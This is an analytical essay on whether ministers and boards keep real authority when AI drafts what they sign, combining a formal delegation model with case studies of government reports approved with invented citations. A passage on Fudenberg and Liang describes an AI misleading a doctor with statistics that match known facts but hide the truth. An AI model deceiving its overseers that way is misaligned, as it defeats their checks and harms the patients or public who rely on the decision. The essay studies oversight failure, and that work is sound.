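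Companies can go bankrupt within a year or two, but even badly run states can last for decades, so competition between states works more slowly and affects only some of what they do. A slow decision about missile defence could be disastrous, but Porto Alegre loses nothing to a rival city by taking 169 days to pass a law on water meters. Most laws are probably more like the water-meter law.

In one version of Critch's story, competition reaches states in another way. Some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen their rules or become less significant. Governments already compete for investment this way. This pressure would weaken the rules on companies, including any requirement that a human director approve certain decisions, but it gives a government much less reason to stop requiring its own ministers' signatures.

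*Gradual disempowerment*, a guide to the problem from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical board that changes direction against the advice of its AI systems. The company's share price plummets because the AI had a far better strategy. Other boards would learn not to override their own AI systems.

A minister's bad override doesn't show up in a share price, and its harm is as hard to trace as that of a bad regulation. Political incentives may still be enough to discourage overrides. A minister who follows the AI's advice and fails can say that everyone relied on it, while one who overrules it and fails takes the blame alone. Good overrides are also easy to miss. Suppose a minister blocks ten AI-drafted rules, and six would have caused accidents. The public sees the harm from the four mistakes but not the accidents that never happened. People could conclude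 that ministers should never overrule the AI, even though this minister was right more often than not.

This gives ministers a good reason to stop overruling the AI, which makes their approval a formality. It gives legislators a reason to abolish that approval only if ministers keep overruling the AI.

Removing the requirement for human approval would take a change in the law, and legislators would sometimes be voting away their own powers. Voters might accept this if they distrusted politicians and public services were improving. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state that no longer needed its citizens' taxes or labour would face fewer consequences for ignoring their objections. That would require AI to do most of the work in the economy, so the argument has little bearing on the next few elections.

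Removing human approval through a series of small changes is easier to imagine. A legislature might let a schedule of charges update automatically, then extend the arrangement to safety limits. Courts can make a department follow an approval requirement that is still in force, but once a legislature has properly repealed it, courts generally need a constitutional ground to object. Constitutions tend to protect a parliament's vote more firmly than a minister's signature on a minor rule, so legislatures would probably remove approval for minor rules first.

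Companies may get around laws that require human oversight without seeking their repeal. Kulveit and colleagues treat such laws as stopgaps, because the more value a law sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it. A company that must keep a human signature can give the signer a thousand documents a day, which makes the approval nominal again.

### Hidalgo's software voters

Some people would welcome a smaller role for politicians. In April 2018 César Hidalgo, then at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk that TED published as *A bold idea to replace politicians*. A trade-press report by Michelen (2018), *MIT Media Lab Project Aims to Replace Politicians with Artificial Intelligence*, took that idea literally. But in *Augmented Democracy*, the project's list of questions and answers, Hidalgo says he does not propose to replace current democracies and wants only experimental systems with non-binding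 results.

Hidalgo proposes giving each citizen a software agent, or "digital twin", that would predict how they would vote on a bill before parliament. It would learn from questionnaires, the citizen's corrections and, with their consent, other data such as their reading habits. Citizens would choose the prediction algorithm from an open market and could change it at any time. Hidalgo wants each person to store their own data, so that no single company controls the system.

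He wants to use software because people have little time and attention for politics. Madrid let residents decide how to spend about €30 million, but only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean website that asks citizens about Senate bills has run for more than a decade and still attracts only a few thousand votes per bill. He says a society could give the agents any share of its decisions, from one in a million to most of them. If every agent copied the vote of its owner's representative, the result would be the same as today's democracy.

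In a TED poll on Twitter, 47 per cent favoured the idea and 53 per cent opposed it. Hidalgo points out that TED's followers lean towards technology, and that many people thought the question was about software that elects politicians. The poll is weak evidence that voters would accept even his cautious version.

In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) later tested how well language models could predict people's political choices. They used data from 267 volunteers in Brazil, who had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election. They adjusted six language models using the choices of half of the volunteers, along with their age, education, politics and other characteristics, then had the models predict the other half's choices. The best model, LLaMA-2, was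 right about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models were generally more accurate than assuming that people always prefer their own side's proposals. All six were less accurate for conservatives than for liberals, and less accurate for people without a college education.

Those models are old now, and a twin with more information about its owner might do better. But the uneven accuracy matters more than the average. Suppose 520 conservatives support a bill and 480 liberals oppose it, and the agents vote correctly for 70 per cent of the conservatives and 80 per cent of the liberals. These accuracy figures are invented. The agents would cast 364 votes for the bill on behalf of conservatives and 96 on behalf of liberals, so it would lose by 460 to 540 although a majority wanted it.

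If Hidalgo's experiment ever became binding, citizens would have the same problem as leaders who sign what they cannot fully review. They could correct their agents only by reading the bills, and he wants agents because people don't have time to read them. He says that neither people nor the technology were ready, and that the point of unofficial experiments is to learn before changing anything. He also stresses that the agents are meant to prompt debate.

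### Objections to the larger argument

80,000 Hours lists several reasons to doubt that gradual disempowerment is a pressing problem. Advanced AI might help people solve it, if they avoid the other dangers of AI. Systems that aren't scheming against people may be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. There may be no good solutions, and a future where AI systems hold most of the power might be a good one. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain about how likely these scenarios are, and recommends more research.

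Kulveit and colleagues anticipate some of these doubts. They accept that people might notice a loss of control, but think that losses in one area make resistance harder in the others. For example, companies that make money from AI can spend it on lobbying. They also doubt that one institution can safely correct another. If citizens rely on the state to share out the wealth that AI produces, the state gains power over them just as it needs them less. They argue that having every AI system follow its instructions would not be enough, because the instructions may come from a company or government under pressure to hand over control.

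The reply about institutions is their best, but it doesn't establish how fast any of this would happen. Their larger conclusion also depends on AI outperforming people at almost every kind of work. Human approval could become nominal with much less capable AI, for example in a department that uses today's language models and has too few reviewers. Someone can therefore reject the prediction of human extinction and still worry about ministers signing what they can't fully review.

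### Where the views part

Someone who sees AI drafting as ordinary delegation disagrees with someone who expects nominal approval or formal removal on five main points.

1. **Whether reviewers catch the errors.** If trained reviewers routinely miss invented sources, a careful signer gains little from having a review chain.
2. **Whether AI resembles earlier outside drafters.** Lobbyists and consultants wrote documents for governments long before ChatGPT. If leaders kept control of that work, AI may be a cheaper version of it. If they didn't, the precedent counts against ordinary delegation.
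3. **What the law requires of the signer.** Some office-holders have a duty of personal consideration, which means that they must turn their own minds to the decision. A court that enforces this strictly can strike down a decision that a minister signed without thought. If a short briefing is enough, much nominal approval is lawful.
4. **Whether volume defeats deliberation.** The gap between writing and reading speed matters less if a parliament or board can limit how many drafts it considers, and much more if it has a legal duty to deal with everything that arrives.
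5. **Whether a formality lasts.** Those who expect formal removal think that empty approval is unstable. Others can point to monarchs who still assent to laws that they no longer influence.

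## A model of when a signer still decides

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from economics. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) started from Weber's account of officials who control much of a bureaucracy they do not own, and asked when someone with the right to decide will actually use it. Their examples include boards dominated by top executives and presidents who control only a small number of their governments' decisions. In their model, approving a proposal without understanding it can be sensible, and the model helps to show when it stops being so.

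### How the model works

A signer has the legal right to choose among several options. A drafter investigates them and proposes one. At first neither knows which options are good, and at least one is so bad that an uninformed signer would rather do nothing than pick at random. The signer can also investigate, but this takes time and effort.

1. The signer investigates, and learns which option is best with probability E.
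2. The drafter investigates, finds a workable option with probability e, and proposes it.
3. If the signer has learned which option is best, they choose it, whatever the drafter proposed.
4. If the signer has learned nothing, they approve the drafter's proposal, which on average is better than doing nothing.
5. If neither has found anything, nothing happens.

At step 4 the signer has formal authority and the drafter has real authority.

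The best option is worth B to the signer, and the drafter's choice is worth a share α of that on average. Aghion and Tirole use α for differences in aims, such as an official's preference for whichever rule is easiest to administer. For a language model, α also has to cover mistakes. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that someone who delegates can lose out even when the agent shares their aims, because the two have different information.

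In the full model the drafter also chooses how hard to work, and works less hard if the signer is likely to overrule them. A language model has no such morale, so a simplified version can hold e fixed. If checking costs the signer cE²/2, their expected net value is:

EB + (1 − E)eαB − cE²/2

The first term covers the cases where the signer finds the best option, and the second those where they approve the drafter's choice. A little more checking replaces an outcome worth αeB on average with one worth B, at an extra cost of cE. The signer stops when the gain equals the cost:

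E = (B/c)(1 − αe)

So the signer checks more when the stakes are high, and less when checking is expensive or the drafter is good.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that B and c both equal 1 and α is 0.9. If the drafter finds a workable option half the time, the signer chooses E = 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. The drafter's choice prevails when the signer fails and the drafter succeeds, which happens in 0.45 × 0.5, or 22.5 per cent, of cases. The signer's net value is 0.55 + 0.2025 − 0.15125, or about 0.60.

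| Drafter | Signer's E | Cases the drafter decides | Signer's net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Succeeds half the time, α = 0.9 | 0.55 | 22.5% | 0.60 |
| Always succeeds, α = 0.9 | 0.10 | 90% | 0.905 |
| Always succeeds, signer believes α = 0.9 but it is 0.3 | 0.10 | 90% | 0.365 |
| Always succeeds, signer knows α = 0.3 | 0.70 | 30% | 0.545 |

Defenders of ordinary delegation can point to the third row, where the signer gives up nine decisions in ten and is much better off. But the signer behaves in exactly the same way in the fourth row and ends up worse off than with no drafter at all, which supports the worry about empty approval. With this much checking, the signer is worse off than with no drafter whenever the true α is below 0.45.

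Most of the fall from 0.905 to 0.365 happens because the drafter is worse. A signer who knew this would check seven times as hard and still get only 0.545. The remaining 0.18 is lost because the signer misjudges the drafter. This supports a qualified version of the delegation view, which *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches by a different argument. It finds that delegating particular kinds of problem can be rational even if the AI's values differ moderately from one's own, but that delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment.

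The signer in the third row still finds the best option in one case in ten, so their approval is more than a formality. But the signer in the model can choose any of the options, while a minister who receives only a recommendation may never hear of the others. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to this case and concludes that a system that picks the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority "even if managers retain formal sign-off".

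### How a signer could know whether to trust the drafter

Everything in the example depends on the signer's estimate of α, and a good estimate takes a lot of checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, calculates the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile. Suppose it takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten to repair it, while a missed error takes 600 minutes to deal with later. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85 per cent of drafts contain an error. To be 95 per cent confident that the drafter's error rate is below that threshold, someone has to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. At three drafts a week this would take more than two years, by which time the department would probably be using a different model.

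In Lijo's model, trusting drafts too much wastes more time than trusting them too little. Believing that errors are ten times rarer than they are wastes about 33 minutes a draft, including the time spent dealing with missed errors, while believing that they are ten times more common wastes about seven. Lijo also ran a small experiment in which an AI reviewer checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When he told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs instead of none. He says the experiment is not direct evidence about people.

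Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described similar habits. They said they checked less when they were rushed, when the stakes were low, and after the AI had been right repeatedly. One became careful again after the AI cited an article that did not exist. These are their own accounts, so they are weaker evidence than the official reports that passed review with invented sources.

A drafter might also mislead the signer deliberately, and checking its claims against known facts may not reveal this. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives a medical example. A doctor knows that a risky treatment helps 40 per cent of patients. The doctor gives the AI one more fact about each patient, which splits them into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and asks what share of each group the treatment would help. The AI reports that it would help two-thirds of the larger group and nobody in the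 smaller one. This matches the known 40 per cent, but so would the treatment helping everybody in the smaller group and nobody in the larger one. If that were the truth, a doctor who relied on the report would treat the larger group and leave the smaller one untreated.

Fudenberg and Liang would limit how many cases the AI can affect. If an AI can single out only 1 per cent of a mostly healthy population, it can cause at most 1 per cent to be treated wrongly. A ministry could similarly let a model redraft only one schedule of a regulation, though this limits the benefit of a good model just as much.

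### Longer documents and fading skill

A longer document takes more effort to check, which raises c. If c doubles in the third row of the table, the signer's chance of finding the best option halves to 5 per cent, but their net value falls only from 0.905 to 0.9025, which they would hardly notice. If they have misjudged the drafter, as in the fourth row, the same doubling reduces their net value from 0.365 to about 0.33.

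Losing skill also raises c, because someone out of practice takes longer to check the same page. Suppose years of light checking raise c from 1 to 4. With a good drafter the signer still gets 0.901. Then a new version of the model arrives, α drops to 0.3, and the signer finds out at once. With their old skill they would have raised E to 0.70 and kept 0.545. With c at 4, they raise E only to 0.175 and keep 0.36, about what a fully skilled signer would keep without noticing the drop.

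*The Institutional Window* (2026) describes how the skill fades. In its model, people learn by dealing with the AI's failures and forget when the AI does the work, so they keep their skill only if they stay engaged in at least this share of it:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn and γ is how fast they forget. If φ and γ are equal, people need to stay engaged in 67 per cent of the work when the AI fails half the time, 91 per cent when it fails one time in ten, and 99 per cent when it fails one time in a hundred. The share rises because a better AI leaves people fewer mistakes to learn from. This result holds unless checking a correct answer teaches people as much as diagnosing a wrong one. The signer in the worked example instead checks less as the drafter improves.

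Deadlines and shared responsibility also reduce checking. Aghion and Tirole show that the more urgent a decision is, the more likely a signer is to rubber-stamp it. A 30-day target would probably have this effect. They add that directors who only get involved once the annual report arrives usually have to rubber-stamp it. When several people share the benefit of a good decision, each has less reason to investigate. If 36 councillors each counted only a thirty-sixth of the benefit, each would have about one chance in 400 of finding the best option in the third row's case. Together they would find it about 9 per cent of the time, slightly less often than one signer alone.

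### Whose gain counts

The signer's net value subtracts the signer's own effort, but the public mostly cares about the result. Without that subtraction, the public gets 1.00 in the first row of the table, 0.75 in the second and 0.91 in the third. The signer gains at each step, but a mediocre drafter leaves the public worse off, because the signer cuts back effort by more than the drafter makes up for.

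This depends on how well signers checked drafts before AI. If c is 2, an unaided signer finds the best option half the time, and the public gains from every improvement in the drafter. People who think ministers never understood much of what they signed should therefore worry less about AI drafts than people who think ministers did.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict. A worker can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over unchecked. In the paper's illustrative figures, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI only 65 per cent. For a worker who is poor at spotting errors, and for whom doing the task by hand takes 2.5 units of effort, the payoff is 2.0 from doing the task and 3.1 from passing on the AI's answer unchecked. The worker can therefore prefer the unchecked answer without being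 lazy or mistaken about the AI. The institution loses more from failure, and its payoff falls from 6.75 to 4.9 when the worker makes that choice. Huang and colleagues also find that a small difference in checking ability can separate a worker who checks everything from one who checks nothing.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, had already applied Aghion and Tirole's framework to AI, from the standpoint of an organisation choosing whether a person or an AI decides. The AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants, but a person has less reason to find out which options are good if the AI will decide anyway. An organisation that wants the person to make this effort is more likely to give them the decision and to spend less on making the AI reliable. It may even adopt a biased AI.

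If the organisation is a legislature and the person is a minister, this is an argument for keeping the minister's sign-off even when the AI is better, but it doesn't always justify making the AI worse. In the worked example, cutting e from 1 to 0.5 makes the signer put much more effort into checking, but leaves both the signer and the public worse off. A weaker AI would be better only if the signer's effort had some further value, such as maintaining their skill.

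Later work extends this to boards and to the order of review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a chief executive who can ask either the board or an AI for help. Asking the board suggests that the executive isn't up to the job and risks dismissal, while asking the AI is private and nearly free, so the board hears less. Shareholders respond by choosing a friendlier board so that the executive will talk to it again, and this board monitors less. Giving the directors AI as well weakens the effect, but reverses it only if AI helps them considerably more than it helps the executive. The model assumes that directors can solve any problem the executive brings them, which overstates their ability.

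In *Optimal Integration*, Zhong considers reviewers who each correct some errors and add others, and concludes that the last word should go to whoever corrects the most relative to the new errors they introduce. In an invented example, a fifth of drafts contain an error. An AI corrects 60 per cent of errors and introduces errors into 1 per cent of sound drafts, while a minister corrects 30 per cent and introduces errors into 5 per cent. If the minister goes last, 10.7 per cent of drafts end up wrong, and if the AI goes last, 8.0 per cent do. The result is a respectable argument for formal removal if a minister's only job is to catch errors.

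### What the models leave out

In Aghion and Tirole's model, signers care about a decision because a good one is worth more to them, and they don't have to explain it to a court or a parliament. Raising B for signers who face punishment for mistakes could add accountability to the model, but punishing or rewarding results gives signers less reason to check as AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves this for people paid by the accuracy of the final output. If the AI makes one mistake in a hundred documents, perfect checking raises accuracy by only one percentage point, so the bonus for a correct document has to be a hundred times the cost of checking it. The bonus grows without limit as the AI's mistakes become rarer.

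The models also treat a good decision as equally good whoever makes it. Danaher disagrees in his objection to algocracy, because he thinks citizens are entitled to decisions that they can take part in and understand. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, describes a society that understands more than any of its members because people trust experts' understanding, and he thinks AI agents disrupt this arrangement. A minister who approves an engineer's safety limit can at least assume that the engineer understands it. If an AI drafts the limit, α might be just as high even if nobody understands it.

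Finally, the model omits errors that many signers share. Suppose 100 cities each approve an AI-drafted by-law, and each by-law has a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious mistake. If the mistakes are independent, about five cities will have a bad by-law, and the others can show them how to fix it. If all the cities use the same AI and any mistake it makes appears in every by-law, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 100 are bad. Each signer faces the same risk in both cases, so each checks just as carefully in both.

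Comparing drafts would not help much, because a mayor who saw the same clause in 99 other cities would probably find that reassuring. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of mistake, called correlation neglect, in its model of when AI advice makes human decisions worse. Using AI to check AI has the same weakness. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that if the checker and the drafter fail in the same ways, measures of checking can look stable while real quality falls.

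Shared risk also affects whether signers should have to check more than they would choose to. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that buy both AI capacity and checking. Without a shared risk, the firms do not necessarily check too little, and a small coordinated cut in checking would make people better off. With a shared risk, moving some spending from AI capacity to checking makes people better off, because each firm's checking also protects the others.

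## Official reports approved with invented sources

Many more people handled South Africa's draft national AI policy than Porto Alegre's water-meter bill, but none of them noticed that at least six of the policy's 67 references did not exist. Language models generate plausible text, which can include a reference with an author, journal and page numbers for an article that does not exist. Governments in several countries have published documents with such invented sources, and these documents are the best available evidence of what successive reviewers miss.

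### South Africa's draft AI policy

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies wrote the policy. It proposed a National AI Commission and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI, according to The Citizen's *AI policy collapse forces reset*. Before the public saw it, the draft went through these hands:

- **The drafting officials.** They used ChatGPT to edit the document, as the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, later told Parliament. They did not disclose this, and they did not check the references.
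- **The impact assessors.** The draft obtained a certificate under the government's socio-economic impact assessment system. That process looks at a policy's likely effects.
- **Senior officials in other departments.** Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026) reported in February that every cluster of directors-general had agreed to the draft, and took this as a sign of broad support.
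- **The acting director-general.** Omega Shelembe wrote the foreword, which praised the draft's "deeper focus on the ethical governance of AI systems", as quoted in the Mail & Guardian's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fake citations* (2026).
- **The minister.** Solly Malatsi gave the department comments from the first draft onwards, but did not have the references checked.
- **The Cabinet.** It approved the draft on 25 March 2026, together with a special sitting on 1 April.

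The government published the draft for comment on 10 April. Two weeks later the news outlet News24 reported that several of the journal articles it cited were fictitious. TechnoMag's *SA Minister Withdraws National AI Policy Draft, AI Actually Wrote It* reprinted part of a letter, made public by the activist Zackie Achmat, that listed six of them. One was an article on legal frameworks for AI, supposedly in volume 41 of the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, pages 207 to 217, which anyone with access to the journal could have checked.

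Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. In a statement carried by SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the policy's credibility. Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, and the notice appeared in the Government Gazette dated 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). By then the department had suspended two officials. ITWeb reported that members of Parliament worried the department was using the two as scapegoats for its own lack of oversight. Jordan-Dyani replied that suspension carried no presumption of guilt.

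Malatsi has been fairly open about not checking the references. He told Parliament that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference", and that nothing had suggested any undeclared use of AI. *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) takes its title from another of his admissions. In September he told Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, that his feedback on the drafts had been "very, very robust". These statements are compatible, because a minister can argue hard about what a policy should do, and get his way, without knowing whether its evidence exists. So I wouldn't call his approval nominal. He may well have had real authority over the proposals, though not over the case for them.

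Malatsi appointed an unpaid panel of experts, led by Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, to advise on a replacement draft. In May the department planned to take the draft to Cabinet by November and publish it in January 2027, but the Cabinet date has since slipped to March 2027, a year after Cabinet approved the original. In November 2026 the officials responsible told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it, and its chair said that members were asking who was running the department, according to iAfrica's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*.

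### Deloitte's report for Australia's employment department

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software used to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The review covered the computer code. Deloitte delivered a 237-page report dated 4 July 2025, and the department published it that month.

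Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, read a passage in a Deloitte report that credited a colleague, the constitutional lawyer Lisa Burton Crawford, with a book outside her field. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) quotes him as saying he knew at once that "it was either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". The report also cited academic papers that did not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a federal court judgment. Rudge alerted the press, and the Australian Financial Review broke the story in late August.

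Deloitte put its name to the report without looking up the sources, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations accepted and published it without looking them up either. The department learned of the problem from a journalist. Emails it later released show a deputy secretary forwarding the journalist's enquiry to Deloitte and asking for a response and assurance by the end of the day. The Finance Department, which also had questions for Deloitte, told a Senate hearing that it too had found out from the media.

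Deloitte's corrected version is dated 26 September. Region, a Canberra news site, reported that the department posted it on Friday 3 October, as much of the country left for a long weekend. The new version removed more than a dozen errors and disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to the disclosure quoted in Briefly's *Deloitte is giving the Australian government a partial refund*, the department had licensed the software and hosted it on its own cloud account. If so, the department supplied the tool but did not ask what it had produced.

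Deloitte's contract was worth about A$440,000, or US$290,000. The firm repaid its final instalment of A$97,587, a little over a fifth of the total, according to a press release from two Australian Greens senators, *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Some reports confuse the two amounts.

### The US health department's teen-pregnancy notices

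The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) runs a grant programme to prevent teenage pregnancy, for which Congress provided $101 million for 2026. By law, three-quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has shown to work. On 23 June 2026 HHS issued two notices inviting applications, both requiring grantees to teach "body literacy", which HHS defined as understanding how the body functions in a state of health.

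The notices cited seven articles in support of body literacy, although they acknowledged a "near absence" of national standards for teaching it. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the local governments and charities that sued HHS in July, looked up all seven. She reported that two appeared to be made up and that three were not in the journals named, although similarly titled articles had been published elsewhere. She did not challenge the other two.

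Judge Christopher Cooper quoted her findings in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) on 19 August. He wrote that the notices "(remarkably)" cited studies that appeared not to exist or not to support the claims they were cited for, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". His *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) barred HHS from carrying out the new policy while the case continues. He declined to restore the grants HHS had already cancelled.

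The apparently non-existent studies mattered less to the ruling than most accounts suggest. HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026) gives the impression that they decided the case, but they take up part of one paragraph in a 61-page opinion. Cooper blocked the policy mainly because it was vague, ran against the evidence and lacked an explanation, and he would very probably have done so even if the citations had been flawless. The ruling is also preliminary, and HHS's lawyers had told him that the emergency timetable left no room for a full discussion of the merits. Nobody has established that HHS used AI, though Cooper reasonably inferred it from the kind of mistake.

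This case also shows a use for invented sources. The law required HHS to provide evidence, and little existed. *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), an analysis by the fact-checking site Crosscheck, points out that the faulty citations appear exactly where the statute required proof. An official who asks a language model for studies that support a conclusion will often get some, whether or not anyone has done the research.

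### Other known cases

| Document | Who approved or relied on it | Faults | Who found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Make America Healthy Again" report, US, May 2025 | A commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. | At least 7 studies that did not exist | NOTUS, a news outlet |
| Health workforce plan, Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, May 2025 | The provincial health department, which bought it from Deloitte | At least 4 false citations | A local news outlet |
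| Threat report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 2025 | ENISA | 26 of 492 footnotes | German researchers |
| Police report on visiting football fans, Birmingham, England, October 2025 | West Midlands Police and a local safety advisory group | 1 match that never took place | Journalists and MPs |
| Revised White Paper on immigration, South Africa, 2026 | The South African Cabinet | 102 of 148 references | News24 |

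The West Midlands mistake probably had the most immediate effect. The police report helped persuade the advisory group to keep supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match in Birmingham, and it cited a match against West Ham that never took place. The chief constable vouched for the report without knowing how his staff had produced it, and he told MPs that his force did not use AI. In January 2026 he wrote to correct himself, because the West Ham match had come from Microsoft's Copilot.

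The 102 references counted against the immigration paper may not all be invented. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) calls them all completely fake, but Mokwena's *A for artificial* (2026) reports that some titles were fictitious, some documents were untraceable, and some real works had the wrong authors or dates, a kind of mistake people made long before ChatGPT.

### Why approvers missed the errors

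In all these cases someone outside the review chain found the errors. Rudge knew the supposed author's work, so he could check easily. Talmor was paid to find weaknesses in the notices. News24 had a good story because AI had apparently been used irresponsibly in a policy on its responsible use. Reviewers inside the chain had less to gain, and most were there to check something else. Impact assessors look at a policy's likely effects, and directors-general make sure that it doesn't trespass on their own department's territory. Nobody specialised in checking reference lists, so each reader could assume that the drafters had done it, and more approvals of the same sort would not have helped.

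The time needed for checking does little to explain why the invented references were missed. At ten minutes per reference, as assumed earlier, checking all 67 South African references would take about 11 hours. Checking seven at random would take 70 minutes and have an even chance of finding at least one of the six invented ones, and checking 20 would raise that chance to 89 per cent. In the immigration paper, where more than two-thirds of the references were faulty, looking up just two would have given about a nine in ten chance of finding a faulty one. Very likely, then, nobody who approved that paper looked up even two.

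This is awkward for both main views of AI drafting. People who see it as ordinary delegation can fairly say that a department that never opens its own references has a management problem older than AI. Jordan-Dyani's department has since adopted a policy on responsible AI use, and Home Affairs, which wrote the immigration paper, promised AI checks and declarations. But the delegation view also assumes that review works when nobody is particularly worried, and in these cases it did not. Skipping the references used to be sensible because a person who cited an article had usually at least seen it, and nobody told the reviewers that this was no longer true.

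Malatsi partly blames non-disclosure, telling Parliament that there was "a massive oversight and a non-disclosure around the use of AI", iAfrica reported. Disclosure would have helped, though I doubt it would have been enough. By 2026 any minister responsible for AI policy had good reason to assume that his officials were using ChatGPT.

### Faults that are harder to see

A false footnote is about the easiest serious error to detect. It makes a claim with a yes-or-no answer, and anyone with an internet connection can test that claim without access to the department's files. The other faults an AI draft can contain are harder to spot, and they become harder roughly in this order:

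1. **The source does not exist.** A search settles it within minutes.
2. **The source exists but does not support the claim.** Someone has to read it. Crosscheck says that one of the real articles HHS may have meant covered sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, while HHS cited it on how adolescents make decisions.
3. **The summary is wrong.** Deloitte's report misdescribed Amato, a court case over automated welfare debts. A reader has to know the case to notice.
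4. **The summary is accurate but slanted.** Every sentence in it is true.
5. **An option or objection is missing.** The page contains nothing to look up.

A department might receive 3,000 comments on a proposed rule, 900 of which say that small firms could not afford to comply. An AI digest tells the minister that "some respondents raised concerns about cost". A fact-checker would find no error in that, but a minister who had read "nearly a third" might have decided differently. Somebody would have to read the comments to discover the slant, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each. An omitted option is even harder to detect. If the recommendation compares licensing with registration and never mentions leaving the industry alone, a reader will notice only if they had already thought of it.

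These harder errors are common in AI summaries, at least those from older models. In a 2025 study, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original scientific texts. Most of the ten models made broader claims than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. GPT-4o, the model Deloitte used, was one of three that overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. A summary that changes "the treatment helped these patients" to "the treatment helps patients" contains no invented source, and a minister could easily act on it.

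All the known cases surfaced because of the kinds of error that are easiest to spot. The Amato mistakes were found only after the invented references made people suspicious of the rest. Newer models that search the web will probably invent fewer sources, and I expect more of their errors to be citations of real articles that don't support the claim. AI drafts would then be better on average, but bad ones would be harder to recognise.

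### Whether the findings were unaffected

Organisations caught with invented sources usually reply that their conclusions stand. A note in Deloitte's corrected report, reproduced on the programmer Willison's blog (2025), states that the updates "in no way impact or affect" the report's content, findings and recommendations. The employment department agreed. A critic replied that nobody could trust recommendations based on a flawed and undisclosed method (quoted in a press article reproduced in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report*, 2025).

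Deloitte may be partly right. Its examination of the code would have involved looking at the system, and a fictitious book about constitutional law doesn't change what the software does. But a review of whether penalties are lawful depends on getting the case law right. Deloitte also had an obvious interest in saying that nothing had changed, and it reached that conclusion within about five weeks of the first press reports. Somebody independent would have to redo the legal analysis to settle whether its conclusions hold.

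South Africa's Home Affairs department has a better argument for keeping its policy paper. In *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*, the department says someone seems to have generated the reference list afterwards and attached it, because the text never cites the entries. The policy came from consultation across departments, so the department withdrew the list and kept the paper. I find this believable, but it means an official added 148 references to a Cabinet paper to make it look researched, and readers couldn't know that the list was unconnected to the argument.

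If a report's conclusions don't depend on its sources, the sources were never the reasons for the conclusions. They are an extreme form of the draft reasons described earlier. The policy may still have merit, but citing such sources misleads everyone who relies on the stated reasons. If the conclusions do depend on the sources, someone has to reconsider the conclusions. HHS was in this position because its requirement conflicted with the law unless evidence supported it.

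Malatsi withdrew the whole policy because it had lost credibility, but told Parliament in May that much of its substance "had not been widely contested". The policy had been public for only two weeks when News24's report appeared, and by then the technology investor Stafford Masie had already published an open letter attacking its substance, as TechCentral noted. *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the expert panel has been instructed to judge whether the policy positions are sound, which would be a proper test of Malatsi's claim. The panel has also been told to recommend real sources to replace the fictitious ones. That would correct the citations, but the new sources would have been chosen to fit conclusions already written.

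### What the cases say about error rates

These cases don't show how often current models invent sources. GPT-4o was more than a year old when Deloitte delivered its report, and OpenAI has replaced it several times since. The South African department named ChatGPT but no version, and nobody has said which model HHS used, if any. Officials were still publishing invented sources in 2026, but they may have used old models, free versions or no search tool.

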